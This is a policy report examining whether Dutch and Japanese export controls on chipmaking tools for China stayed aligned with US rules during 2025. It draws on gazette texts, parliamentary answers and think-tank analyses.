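# Did allied alignment on China chip controls weaken during 2025?

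## What allied alignment means, and where it stood at the start of 2025

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced computer chips and to the machines that make them. US officials justify the restrictions on military grounds, saying that advanced chips help design weapons, run surveillance systems and train artificial intelligence (AI) for use in war. The machines matter as much as the chips because a country that can buy the machines can make the chips itself. American companies build only some of these machines; Dutch and Japanese companies build others and export them under Dutch and Japanese law.

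Allied alignment is the degree to which allied export controls on chips and chipmaking tools match US controls in scope, targets and enforcement. It was partial from the beginning. When Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025, the Netherlands and Japan already controlled many of the same tools as the United States, but under narrower laws, with more flexible licensing and without a public blacklist of Chinese chip firms. Any change during 2025 has to be judged against that partial alignment.

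### The tools and their makers

Chips are made on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. In a chip factory, or fab, each wafer goes through hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The machines account for 70 to 80 per cent of the $10 billion to $20 billion that a new fab costs.

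Deposition tools lay thin films on the wafer. Lithography tools project a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and etching tools then remove the material the pattern leaves exposed. Inspection and measuring tools check for defects and misplaced features between steps, since a fault in one layer can ruin everything built on top of it. The fab repeats this cycle layer by layer until the chip is complete.

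Five companies dominate the chipmaking equipment business. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, are strongest in deposition and etching, and KLA, also American, is strongest in inspection. The fifth is Japan's Tokyo Electron. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists Tokyo Electron with ASML under lithography. That is a little loose, because Tokyo Electron makes the machines that coat the wafer before the pattern is projected and develop it afterward, not the ones that project the pattern. It also competes with the American companies in etching and deposition.

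US leverage over China is therefore strong in some steps of chipmaking and missing in others. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* pointed out in March 2023 that American firms are the only or dominant suppliers in several categories of deposition, etching and process control, and that nearly every Chinese fab depends on their equipment. The United States has no comparable producer in lithography. The Dutch company ASML is the world's only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. The Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019, at the request of the first Trump administration.

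China can still buy the next best tool, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which print through a film of water. A fab can use them to print features much finer than their normal resolution by exposing the same layer several times, a technique called multipatterning. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, used them this way to make 7-nanometre-generation chips, including AI chips for Huawei. No American company sells these machines, which are the most important tool China can still import.

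Where American firms do have foreign rivals, the problem is backfilling, in which an allied firm makes a sale that a US firm is barred from making. If Lam Research cannot ship an etching tool to a Chinese fab and Tokyo Electron can ship a similar one, the fab loses little and Lam loses the revenue. US officials saw this from the start. One told Reuters in October 2022 that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Joe Biden, said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe.

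Joining the controls is expensive for the allies. About half of Japan's sales of chipmaking tools went to China in the first three quarters of 2024. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) recalls that some policymakers and executives in Tokyo worried in 2023 that following Washington would provoke Beijing and hurt firms that depend on Chinese customers. Park argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset these uneven costs if it wants the cooperation to last.

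### Four kinds of control, and who may use them

An ally's laws partly determine how far it can match US rules. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, CSIS, March 2025) is the fullest comparison of allies' laws, and it sorts export controls into four kinds.

A list-based control requires a licence for items that meet technical specifications set by the government, whoever the buyer is. An end-user control depends on the buyer. The American version is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled US items only under licence, including Huawei and the memory-chip maker YMTC. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. It often takes the form of a catch-all control, which requires a licence even for unlisted goods when the use or the buyer raises concern. Services controls restrict what people do rather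 than the goods they ship. Under the US version, an American engineer needs a licence to help an advanced Chinese fab even if none of its machines are American.

The United States uses all four against Chinese chipmaking. The table compares U.S. powers with those of the Netherlands and Japan, as Allen and Goldston described them in early 2025.

| Kind of control | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
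| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List-based | Yes; can single out China and reach goods made abroad | Yes, including national additions to the EU list; no country singled out | Yes, including national additions to the international lists; no country singled out |
| End-user | Entity List, including Chinese chip firms | None, short of sanctions | End User List, limited to concerns about weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
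| End-use | Covers production of advanced chips in China | Catch-all for weapons of mass destruction, military uses and cyber-surveillance | Catch-all for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| Services | Covers support for advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses | Weapons of mass destruction |

The allies come close to the American position only in list-based controls. Most countries' lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control body of more than forty states that decides by consensus. Russia is a member, and adding a new item can take up to three years even in good conditions. The Netherlands and Japan acted outside it. The Dutch used Article 9 of the EU's regulation on dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), which lets a member state add its own items for public security reasons. Japan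 used its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.

Countries that control the same items do not necessarily restrict them equally. For advanced chips bound for China, US licensing officers start from a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement works as a ban. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply that presumption to its new chipmaking tool controls. The Dutch decide case by case, weighing the end user and the destination, so they can refuse to let a listed tool go to a particular fab without an equivalent of the US Entity List. They cannot easily stop that fab from receiving a tool that is not on the list.

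Allied controls are also weaker because they lack the reach that US rules have abroad. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* observed that companies in allied countries can therefore keep trading with China through overseas subsidiaries. Allen and Goldston give an example from Japan's controls on exports to South Korea. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals there. Japanese firms legally avoided the requirement by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which defeated its purpose.

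Allen and Goldston conclude that the allies already have most or all of the legal authority they need to close these gaps. They say effective controls also require the capacity to enforce them and the will to act. The EU, for instance, already lets its members control services connected with weapons of mass destruction. The United States decided in 2022 that help with advanced chips could count as such a service. European governments have not done the same, and Allen and Goldston call this a political choice. Allied officials also admitted to them that, after Russia invaded Ukraine, their governments used existing powers for restrictions they had previously believed would need new laws.

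That argument is convincing for lists and services. It is weaker for named buyers, because EU members have no end-user control and EU sanctions need unanimity. The Netherlands' failure to blacklist SMIC is therefore poor evidence that it is reluctant. Much better evidence would be a refusal to add a tool to its national list, since it has used that power repeatedly.

### From October 2022 to December 2024

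On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued rules on advanced chips, the tools to make them, and American help to advanced Chinese fabs. "Advanced" meant logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, and storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more. The United States had no prior agreement with its allies, and the rules strained relations with them, according to Rogowsky's *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026).

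In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan reached what Rogowsky describes as a "mutual understanding" with the United States on chip controls, rather than a formal commitment. The three governments never published its terms, so outsiders can compare allied rules with US rules but not with what the allies promised.

Japan and the Netherlands both announced controls in March 2023. Japan's took effect in July and covered 23 types of tool. They were for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection, according to *USMCA Enters Annual Review* by TrendForce, a market research firm. The Dutch order took effect on 1 September, nearly six months after the minister announced it to parliament, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Ministers in both countries said the controls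 were not aimed at any particular country.

Chinese fabs used the delay to import more chipmaking tools. Allen and Goldston cite a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data showing that these imports rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, and that most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

In February 2023, Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee that the deal had three gaps, all of which remained two years later. The allies would not restrict what their citizens did for advanced Chinese fabs, would have no equivalent of the Entity List for Chinese chip firms, and would not specifically control exports that help China build its own chipmaking tools.

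The lists grew in the meantime. Washington widened its own controls in October 2023. Germany, whose firms supply parts and some tools, added equipment for wafer inspection and dry etching to its national list in July 2024, and German officials told CSIS that they aimed to align with the United States. In September 2024 Japan added certain scanning electron microscopes and technology for a newer transistor design. On 7 September the Netherlands extended its licence requirement to more types of DUV lithography equipment. The Dutch minister, Reinette Klever, cited increased security risks, though the government stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that this was not an export ban. Alignment was therefore still increasing slowly in the last months before the US election.

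On 2 December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration issued its largest package in more than a year. It placed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking tool and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024).

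For the allies, the important part was a new use of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or containing it. Washington had used such a rule in 2020 to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from making Huawei's chips, on the ground that TSMC relied on American equipment. The new version applies the same reasoning to the chips inside chipmaking tools. Lithography and etching tools contain chips that control them, and practically every fab in the world that could have made those chips uses some American equipment. If a tool of a specified type contains even one chip, the exporter must therefore presume that US law covers it. The usual allowance for small amounts of US content, in most cases up to 25 per cent of a product's value, does not apply. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that, on this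 logic, the United States could in principle claim control over every chipmaking tool on Earth.

The package contained two such rules. The first covers the most advanced tools and applies to all of China. US officials told CSIS that its threshold for immersion DUV lithography is ASML's Twinscan NXT:2000i, so some less capable immersion machines fall outside this rule. The second covers a much longer list of tools, many of them also useful for older chips, but applies only to transactions involving organisations, such as certain Chinese fabs, that are marked with a special footnote on the Entity List.

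Washington chose not to use most of this power on its closest partners. The allied exemption covers 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia and most of the EU, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. IAPS illustrates the foreign direct product rule with a Japanese toolmaker that needs a US licence to ship to China because it used American machines, software or chips. Under the exemption, however, that toolmaker would generally not need the licence when shipping from Japan.

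The exemption depends mainly on where the exporter ships from. A Dutch firm that ships an advanced tool to China from the Netherlands is subject to Dutch law, but the US rule applies if it ships the same tool from Malaysia. CSIS thought this might suit the Dutch government, because ASML had threatened in early 2024 to move operations abroad and now had less to gain by moving. The rule is less strict for the longer list of tools. A firm with its head office in an exempt country that ships to a footnoted fab from a place like Malaysia needs a US licence for only one category on that list.

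*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) justifies the exemption on the grounds that the exempt governments belong to the multilateral control regimes and "have the authority" to control the key tools. CSIS instead read the exemption as a reward for matching US controls. But the text sets that condition only for countries outside the list, which can win relief from the China-wide rule by adopting equivalent controls. Any of the 33 countries on the list could fall behind the US rules and keep its exemption, which is why McGuire (2025), auditing the remaining gaps for Congress at the end of the year, wanted Washington to suspend the exemption until allied controls matched in full.

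The carve-outs were still part of a political exchange. The Asia Group's client memorandum of 3 December 2024, *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes*, reported that Japan and the Netherlands were expected to announce related controls of their own in return within days or weeks.

### What would count as weakening

"Weakened" can mean several things, and the difference matters for policy. For example, a Dutch minister can complain about Washington without the Netherlands selling China more chipmaking machines. This report therefore distinguishes three outcomes.

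Slippage is a measurable loosening, in which an ally repeals, relaxes or stops enforcing a control, or the gap between allied and US rules widens. The best evidence would be a notice in an official gazette that removes an item or raises a technical threshold. Licences for sales that the same government used to refuse would also count, as would known violations that nobody pursues, but both are harder to see. A government that decides licences case by case can approve more of them without changing the published rule.

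A stall occurs when an ally does not adopt a control that Washington sought or that the governments had provisionally agreed, while existing controls stay in place. Showing one requires a credible record of the request or understanding, and the absence of a rule afterwards. The lapsed understanding on maintenance of tools in China is one example. A stall leaves China no better off legally than before, but it may leave China better off than Washington had planned, and the damage grows with time if Chinese firms find new ways around the old list.

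Friction is public or diplomatic complaint with no change in the rules. Ministers' speeches, angry letters and company lobbying are evidence of it. Friction can be an early sign of slippage, but a government may also complain to satisfy its voters and exporters while it keeps the controls.

Alignment depends on both U.S. and allied rules, so either side can change it. If the United States adds a control and the Netherlands does nothing, the gap between their rules widens even though the Dutch have relaxed nothing. If the United States drops a control that its allies never had, the gap narrows and China can buy more. A change in the gap is therefore weak evidence about the allies until it is clear which side changed its rules.

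Trade figures also need careful interpretation. A jump in Chinese imports of Dutch machines may come from looser licensing, stockpiling before a deadline (as in the summer of 2023), or sales of tools that no government had ever controlled.

Export controls are easy to misdate because they can take effect months after they are announced. The Dutch minister announced the 2023 controls on 8 March, the gazette published them on 30 June, and they took effect on 1 September. With a delay that long, a control can easily take effect after the US administration that asked for it has left office. This happened with a later Dutch order on measuring and inspection tools, which Klever announced on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump's inauguration, and which took effect on 1 April. The order was decided while Biden was in office and looks like the Dutch side of the exchange that The Asia Group had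 described six weeks earlier, though its effective date makes it look like cooperation with Trump.

Such a measure is some evidence about 2025, because the Dutch government could have postponed or withdrawn it between January and April and did not. But letting a finished order take effect is much easier than starting a new one against the wishes of an important exporter. The test of the relationship with Trump is what allied governments decided to do, or not to do, after 20 January 2025. Apparent loosening calls for the same caution, since a machine that reached China in March 2025 under a licence from the previous autumn reflects a decision made in 2024.

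## The Dutch licence requirement for measuring and inspection tools

The Dutch order of January 2025 tripled the number of equipment entries on the national list, from six to eighteen. Yet the Government of the Netherlands said the change covered "only a very limited number of technologies and goods", and gave measuring and inspection equipment as its only example. The order appears to be the last time, up to early December 2026, that the government chose to add a new chipmaking tool to the list.

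The Dutch government gazette, the Staatscourant, published the legal text as *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025). CSIS's English translation, *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, has an accompanying summary that describes a revision of the appendix "to enhance precision and incorporate the latest technical insights". This is accurate but gives little indication that a dozen new kinds of equipment now needed a licence.

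### What the tools do, and which ones need a licence

An optical inspection system finds faults such as a stray particle or a broken line by lighting the wafer and comparing the image with a reference, often the neighbouring chip, which should look identical. An electron-beam system scans the surface with electrons and can detect smaller faults, but it is much slower.

Measuring tools check for problems such as overlay error, the misalignment between a new pattern and the one beneath it. A few nanometres of misalignment can ruin an advanced chip. Overlay is a particular problem for Chinese fabs that rely on multipatterning, because each extra exposure adds another pattern that has to line up.

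Under the Staatscourant text, a defect-inspection system needs an export licence if it handles patterned wafers at least 300 millimetres across, can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, and has at least one of these features:

- a light source with a wavelength below 400 nanometres, which means ultraviolet light or shorter
- an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nanometres or finer
- a cold field emission source, which draws electrons from an unheated tip and produces a narrower beam
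- two or more electron-beam sources, which can speed up the scan

A tool that measures overlay or focus needs a licence if it uses image-based or diffraction-based methods, measures overlay to within 0.5 nanometres, and either fits inside the track (the machine that coats and develops the wafer) or can switch wavelength and take a measurement within 25 milliseconds.

The 21-nanometre figure refers to the size of the defect, not to a generation of chips. Van Gerven (2025), in *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list*, noted that, according to ASML, leading-edge fabs now deal with defects below 10 nanometres. The order therefore covers tools well short of the state of the art. Van Gerven also thought that Nearfield Instruments, a Dutch company whose tools feel the wafer's surface with a tiny probe, would not be covered. The order's wording supports this, since both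 new entries are limited to tools that work with light, electron beams or images.

For most tools on the Dutch list, the licence requirement extends to specially designed parts, software and technology. Klever told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in October 2024 that the Netherlands controls servicing in this way. The order's two entries for measuring and inspection tools contain no such wording. An exporter needs a licence to sell one of these tools to a Chinese fab, but the order does not require a licence for spare parts for a tool the fab already owns.

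The other ten new entries cover two types of cleaning tool, seven types of deposition tool, and upgrades for immersion DUV scanners, the machines that project the pattern. The control on upgrades may matter more to China than the inspection tools that made the headlines, because it applies to machines that Chinese fabs bought years ago. It requires a licence for equipment that raises a controlled scanner's hourly output by as little as 1 per cent. The order also added controls on software that predicts and corrects how a pattern will print, when engineers use it to design masks for DUV lithography.

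The Dutch announcement did not mention the US package of December 2024, but the trade press immediately linked the two. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* described the order as a response to the new US list and reported that ASML would now apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington. That last claim is slightly inaccurate for tools shipped from the Netherlands, because the allied exemption had generally already freed them from the new US licence requirement. The Dutch order closed the gap left by the exemption. Without the order, ASML could have sold inspection tools to Chinese fabs that US law stops KLA from supplying.

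The Dutch requirement still only partly matches US rules. It is broader than rules aimed at China because it applies to every destination outside the EU, but it is less strict because the Dutch government still decides case by case.

### A cheap measure, prepared under Biden

Klever wrote in the explanatory note that very few Dutch companies export the newly listed equipment and that it makes up a small part of their product range. When the Netherlands extended its controls to older immersion scanners, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) predicted nine licence applications initially and five a year afterwards. In January 2025 Klever gave no number but expected less paperwork than earlier changes had caused. The government probably expected a handful of applications a year, though one application can cover a very expensive machine.

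ASML was not worried either. A spokesperson told van Gerven that the company expected "no additional impact" from the Dutch rule. ASML had already said in December that the US package would not change its long-term scenarios for chip demand. The Dutch order may have been minor, or ASML may simply have allowed for it already, but either way the Dutch government was not asking much of its most important toolmaker.

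The order is therefore weak evidence that the Dutch government was willing to make sacrifices for alignment. It is better evidence that the government finished what it had started, since Klever had prepared the order with the industry and signed it on 13 January, while Biden was still in office.

Exporters also had eleven weeks to adjust before this extension took effect, whereas the September 2024 one applied the day after publication. Klever cited the interests of industry both times, saying in September that acting quickly would spare companies serious disadvantages and in January that the delay would let them prepare. Until 1 April a Dutch company could ship the newly listed items without a licence, and licences already issued for other listed equipment stayed valid until they expired.

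### The November 2025 amendment and the EU list

The Netherlands changed its chip-tool rules again in November 2025, but the changes freed no exports from control. A. de Vries, the state secretary who by then handled foreign trade, repealed one national order and deleted five equipment entries from the chip-tool order, which could look like a retreat to someone skimming the gazette.

The reason was an update of the EU's dual-use list, which the European Commission adopted on 8 September and which took effect on 15 November. De Vries explained in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) that most of the items the Commission added were already under Dutch national control, which made the Dutch entries for them redundant.

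The repealed order was the Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024), a supplementary list that included machines for 3D-printing metal parts. Every item on it moved to the EU list, and Dutch customs replaced existing licences with equivalent ones under EU law. Only two products on the updated EU list had not already been subject to Dutch controls, and the government knew of no Dutch company that made or exported them.

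The chip-tool order survived in a shorter form. The table shows what moved.

| Equipment | Joined the Dutch list | Where the control sits since 15 November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion scanners with overlay of 1.50 nm or less | 2023 | EU list |
| Epitaxy tools (which grow crystal layers), two types of deposition tool, protective films for EUV masks | 2023 | EU list |
| Immersion scanners with overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm | September 2024 | Dutch list |
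| Measuring and inspection tools | January 2025 | Dutch list |
| Cleaning tools, seven more types of deposition tool, scanner upgrades | January 2025 | Dutch list |

The scanner entries cover only immersion machines, although they do not use the word "immersion". They apply to machines with a light source of 193 nanometres or longer that can print features of 45 nanometres or less. The entries calculate that feature size as the wavelength multiplied by 0.25 and divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how widely the lens gathers light. For 193-nanometre light, the formula requires an aperture of at least about 1.07, but the aperture of a lens working in air cannot exceed 1. The overlay figure then separates newer machines from older ones by how accurately they align one pattern with another.

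The EU adopted five of the six Dutch equipment entries that predate January 2025 and none of the twelve that Klever added that month. Each member state still decides for itself whether companies need a licence for measuring and inspection tools. Germany imposed a licence requirement for some wafer inspection equipment in 2024.

The move to the EU list makes alignment on the best immersion scanners more durable. The Dutch government could have removed them from its own list with a notice in the gazette, but now the Commission would have to amend the EU list. Until it does, exporters in all 27 member states need a licence. The Dutch government had already told the Tweede Kamer in March 2023 that it would seek international control of these technologies while also acting nationally and within the EU. The update probably resulted more from that plan than from anything Washington did in 2025.

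But national officials still decide on individual licences, so they could have become stricter or more lenient while the list stayed the same. The original order, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), lets the government attach conditions to a licence or withdraw one for reasons of foreign and security policy.

There is no sign of another amendment between November 2025 and early December 2026. Global Trade Alert's *Netherlands*, an entry in an independent database of trade measures, showed no revocation date for the January order in June 2026. That month, van Gerven (2026) wrote in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* that the Netherlands still only partially restricted ASML's exports of immersion DUV machines to China. In spring 2026, the government's English news page, Government of the Netherlands' *Export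 controls on strategic goods and services*, listed nothing after January 2025, but it also omitted the November amendment, so that proves little. A more persuasive point is that members of Congress spent much of 2026 arguing that allied controls were too weak and would have had good reason to publicise a Dutch relaxation.

The published Dutch rules show no weakening, but also no new Dutch initiative after Trump took office. Apart from the controls on the two products added through the EU, every chip-tool control in force dates from January 2025 or earlier.

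### "Each country" decides for itself

Dutch ministers present these controls as their own security policy. An MP asked how the government would keep ASML from becoming a pawn in the US economic struggle with China. Klever answered on 18 December 2024, less than four weeks before signing the order, that each country makes its own analysis of the risks and that the Netherlands decides independently (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, 2024). Klever confirmed that the government was in contact with Washington about export controls but would not discuss what the two sides had said.

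According to the explanatory note of January 2025, the listed equipment is used to make chips with an advanced architecture, which can make a crucial contribution to certain military applications. Klever considered a licence requirement proportionate because of the Netherlands' exceptional position in the supply chain. The public announcement added that buyers can combine these Dutch tools with technology from other countries to produce advanced chips.

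This wording is weak evidence that the Dutch acted independently. EU law allows national additions to the list only on grounds of public security or human rights, so Klever would have needed a security argument whatever the motive. The timing, six weeks after the US package, suggests that Washington strongly influenced the decision. But the Dutch government can believe that the risk is real and still act on it when the Americans press.

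The claim has had practical consequences, because a government that tightens controls on its own assessment can also decide when to stop. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister in 2026, has used it this way. In May, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), he called the Dutch approach "surgical", meaning that it targets specific national security risks, singles out no country and treats each application separately. In June, in the Tweede Kamer's *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026), he objected that a US bill to impose American controls on allied exporters conflicted with the principle that the Netherlands shapes its own policy.

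Later that month, after reports that US officials feared China might have obtained an EUV machine, an MP asked whether the Netherlands should listen to its partners without letting unproven allegations or foreign pressure steer its controls. Sjoerdsma answered that question with only "Ja" on 10 July (*Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026). In the same letter, he called the Dutch controls robust and said the authorities saw no grounds for enforcement action at that point. The government's language was blunter by November. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), and Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

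## Japan's new controlled items and end-user listings

Japan's cabinet approved a package of new chip controls on 25 March 2025, two months after Trump took office. The package is therefore better evidence about alignment under Trump than the Dutch order, which Klever signed a week before the inauguration.

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which runs the country's export controls, published the draft list of new items on 31 January 2025. On the same day it proposed reforming the catch-all control and announced that it was adding 42 organisations to the End User List. Of the three measures, only the new items have much to do with keeping advanced chipmaking out of China.

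### The items controlled from 28 May 2025

Press reports counted 21 new semiconductor and quantum items. But *２０２４年度定例のリスト改正等を含むパブリックコメントが開始* (2025), an article from CISTEC, a Japanese non-profit centre that advises exporters, lists 15 items related to advanced semiconductors, four related to quantum computers, and two related to neither (metal 3D printers and a high-temperature coating technology).

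METI took public comments until 1 March. After the cabinet's approval, METI issued the detailed specifications on 3 April, and the controls took effect on 28 May. Writing for TIMEWELL, which sells export-control software, Hamamoto (2026) compared the old and new text of the ordinance in *Japan's 2025 Advanced Semiconductor Export Control Amendment and All-Destination Licensing*. Many of the additions Hamamoto found resemble entries in the Dutch order of January 2025.

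| Japan, from 28 May 2025 | Dutch order, from 1 April 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Inspection tools for patterned wafers of 300 mm or more, for defects of 21 nm or less | Same wafer and defect sizes |
| Tools that measure a wafer's shape before exposure, to improve overlay or focus | Tools that measure overlay or focus |
| Equipment used in or with immersion DUV machines | Upgrades for immersion DUV scanners |
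| Software that calculates mask patterns for DUV lithography | Software that predicts and corrects how such patterns print |
| Tools that clean one wafer at a time using supercritical carbon dioxide or sublimation drying | Two types of cleaning tool |
| Certain etching, annealing, ion-implantation and imprint lithography tools | No counterpart |

Annealing tools heat the wafer very briefly to repair or activate its material, and ion implanters shoot charged atoms into it to change how it conducts electricity. Japan also added masks, design software for multipatterning, and software for combining several chips in one package. Its new entry for AI chips covers those that, among other conditions, exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips and score at least 6,000 on a standard measure of processing performance.

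The quantum items are supporting equipment, such as refrigerators that hold a device within a tenth of a degree of absolute zero. Hamamoto found no entry for quantum computers themselves, although press reports had led exporters to expect one. This is because Japan had controlled them since September 2024, according to CISTEC's account of the previous year's changes.

Japanese list controls apply to every destination, so a toolmaker needs a licence to ship one of these machines to Arizona as well as to Shanghai. Procedures can be lighter for 27 trusted countries, which include the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea but not Taiwan or China. An exporter that finds that its product meets the specifications applies to METI with documents on the buyer and the intended use, and officials look for ties to the military or defence research. Because the ordinance names no country, its effect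 on China depends on how METI decides individual applications. In 2023, Japan declined to presume that it would refuse applications for China.

The new items are still good evidence of alignment. The 21-nanometre threshold is arbitrary, so Japan and the Netherlands are unlikely to have chosen it separately. They probably worked from the same American proposals, as part of the exchange The Asia Group had reported.

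The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) attributes the changes to agreements in the international export control regimes. That explanation fits the items in its summary, which include iodine pentafluoride and catalysts for making heavy water, better than it fits the chip inspection tools. If the Wassenaar members had agreed to control those tools, the EU would probably have added them to its list in 2025, and it did not. METI's draft said the measures were taken "under international coordination", which could also cover deals among a few allies. METI's advisory committee had recommended in April 2024 that Japan and like-minded countries control some items before the regimes agreed on them.

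Officials had done preparatory work while Biden was in office, so the Japanese cabinet was partly finishing what they had started. But it had more chances to stop than the Dutch government did. It could have let the draft lapse after the comment period, or removed from it the tools that mattered most to Japanese exporters, without repealing an existing rule. It went ahead while Trump was threatening allies with tariffs.

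Japan also had its own reasons for the controls. The government worried that advanced chips could improve precision-guided weapons and that quantum computers could break encryption, according to Thomson Reuters' *Japan expands export controls* (2025). Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, gave a more commercial explanation in Deep News' *Japan and South Korea Seek FTA with China* (2025), saying that besides facing American pressure, Japan and South Korea are reluctant to see China advance quickly in this industry. If García-Herrero is right, Japan may keep its controls despite considerable irritation with Washington.

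Not every change to Japan's control list has tightened it, and a gazette notice of a relaxation can be misleading as evidence of weaker alignment. In September 2024, METI added a second test to its lithography control, limiting it to machines that align successive patterns to within 2.4 nanometres. CISTEC correctly classified this as a relaxation, since Japan no longer controlled some less accurate machines. But the change brought Japan closer to the Dutch rules, because it took effect on 8 September, the day after the Netherlands had extended its own control to machines with the same overlay figure.

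The January 2025 draft also contained small concessions. METI proposed to let exporters use a general licence, instead of applying for each sale, for certain pressure gauges and filter parts used in chipmaking, including for some countries outside the regimes. After years of reviewing such exports, it had judged that the risk of diversion was low. The change would reduce paperwork for minor components, and it would be a stretch to call it a weakening of controls.

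### The catch-all reform of 9 October 2025

Before October, Japan's catch-all control for conventional weapons required a company selling unlisted goods to China to get a licence only if METI told it to apply for one. The reform, which METI promulgated on 9 April, requires the company to look for warning signs itself when it sells certain goods.

| Destination | Conventional-weapons catch-all before 9 October 2025 | Since then |
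| --- | --- | --- |
| China and most other countries | Licence only if METI notifies the exporter | Exporter must also check the use and the buyer for six groups of goods |
| Countries under a UN arms embargo | Exporter checks the use | Exporter checks the use and the buyer |
| The 27 trusted countries | None | Licence if METI notifies the exporter |

The six groups are machine tools, integrated circuits, aircraft and their parts, navigational radio equipment, other navigational equipment, and inspection equipment. An exporter needs a licence if it learns the buyer will use the goods for conventional weapons, or if the buyer's record raises that concern. CISTEC expected a large increase in companies' internal checks. It also called the new power over trusted countries groundbreaking, because Japan had never applied a catch-all control to them. For example, METI can now stop a sale to a trading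 company in Belgium if it suspects the goods will go elsewhere.

Russia prompted the reform more than China did. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025), a November seminar presentation, explained that Japanese machine tools and electronic components had turned up in the production of conventional weapons after Russia invaded Ukraine. The advisory committee recommended the change in the same April 2024 report that covered the list controls, months before Trump returned to office.

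Under the catch-all reform, a Japanese company selling ordinary, unlisted chips to a Chinese drone maker must now consider whether the drones are for an army, and apply for a licence if they appear to be. But the controls still depend on a connection with weapons, whereas American end-use rules also cover the production of advanced chips, whatever the chips are for. If a Chinese fab making AI processors for commercial data centres wants an etching tool that falls just below the specifications on Japan's list, the reform gives METI no obvious new ground for stopping the sale. The reform therefore slightly narrows the gap that Wolf described to the Senate in 2023 where the buyer is military, but leaves it about the same for chipmakers.

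### What a place on the End User List means

METI has published the End User List since 2002 to help exporters apply the catch-all control. The list names foreign organisations that may be involved in developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. METI added conventional weapons to those categories on 9 October 2025, together with the catch-all reform.

An exporter of goods that are not on Japan's control list must check whether the user is on METI's Foreign End User List. If it is, METI's *「外国ユーザーリスト」について* (2025), the legal notice for the October revision, requires a licence unless the goods' use and the terms of the deal make it clear that the goods will not help to develop weapons. The exporter makes that judgement first, so if it is satisfied that a listed university wants a microscope for teaching biology, it can ship the microscope without asking METI. METI's announcements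 state each time that the list "is not an embargo list".

The US Entity List is much stricter than Japan's end-user list. Its licence requirement applies even if the exporter judges the sale harmless, and officials review many applications with a presumption of denial. A US listing can also affect suppliers in other countries, whereas the Japanese list applies to exports from Japan.

The two lists also differ in size. *Japan adds Chinese nuclear weapons lab and others to WMD concern list*, a Daily Mirror (Sri Lanka) report on the December 2023 revision, counted 101 Chinese entries on Japan's list and about 600 on the American one, but cautioned that the two governments count entries differently. Japan's list had more entries for Iran (223) and North Korea (153) than for China.

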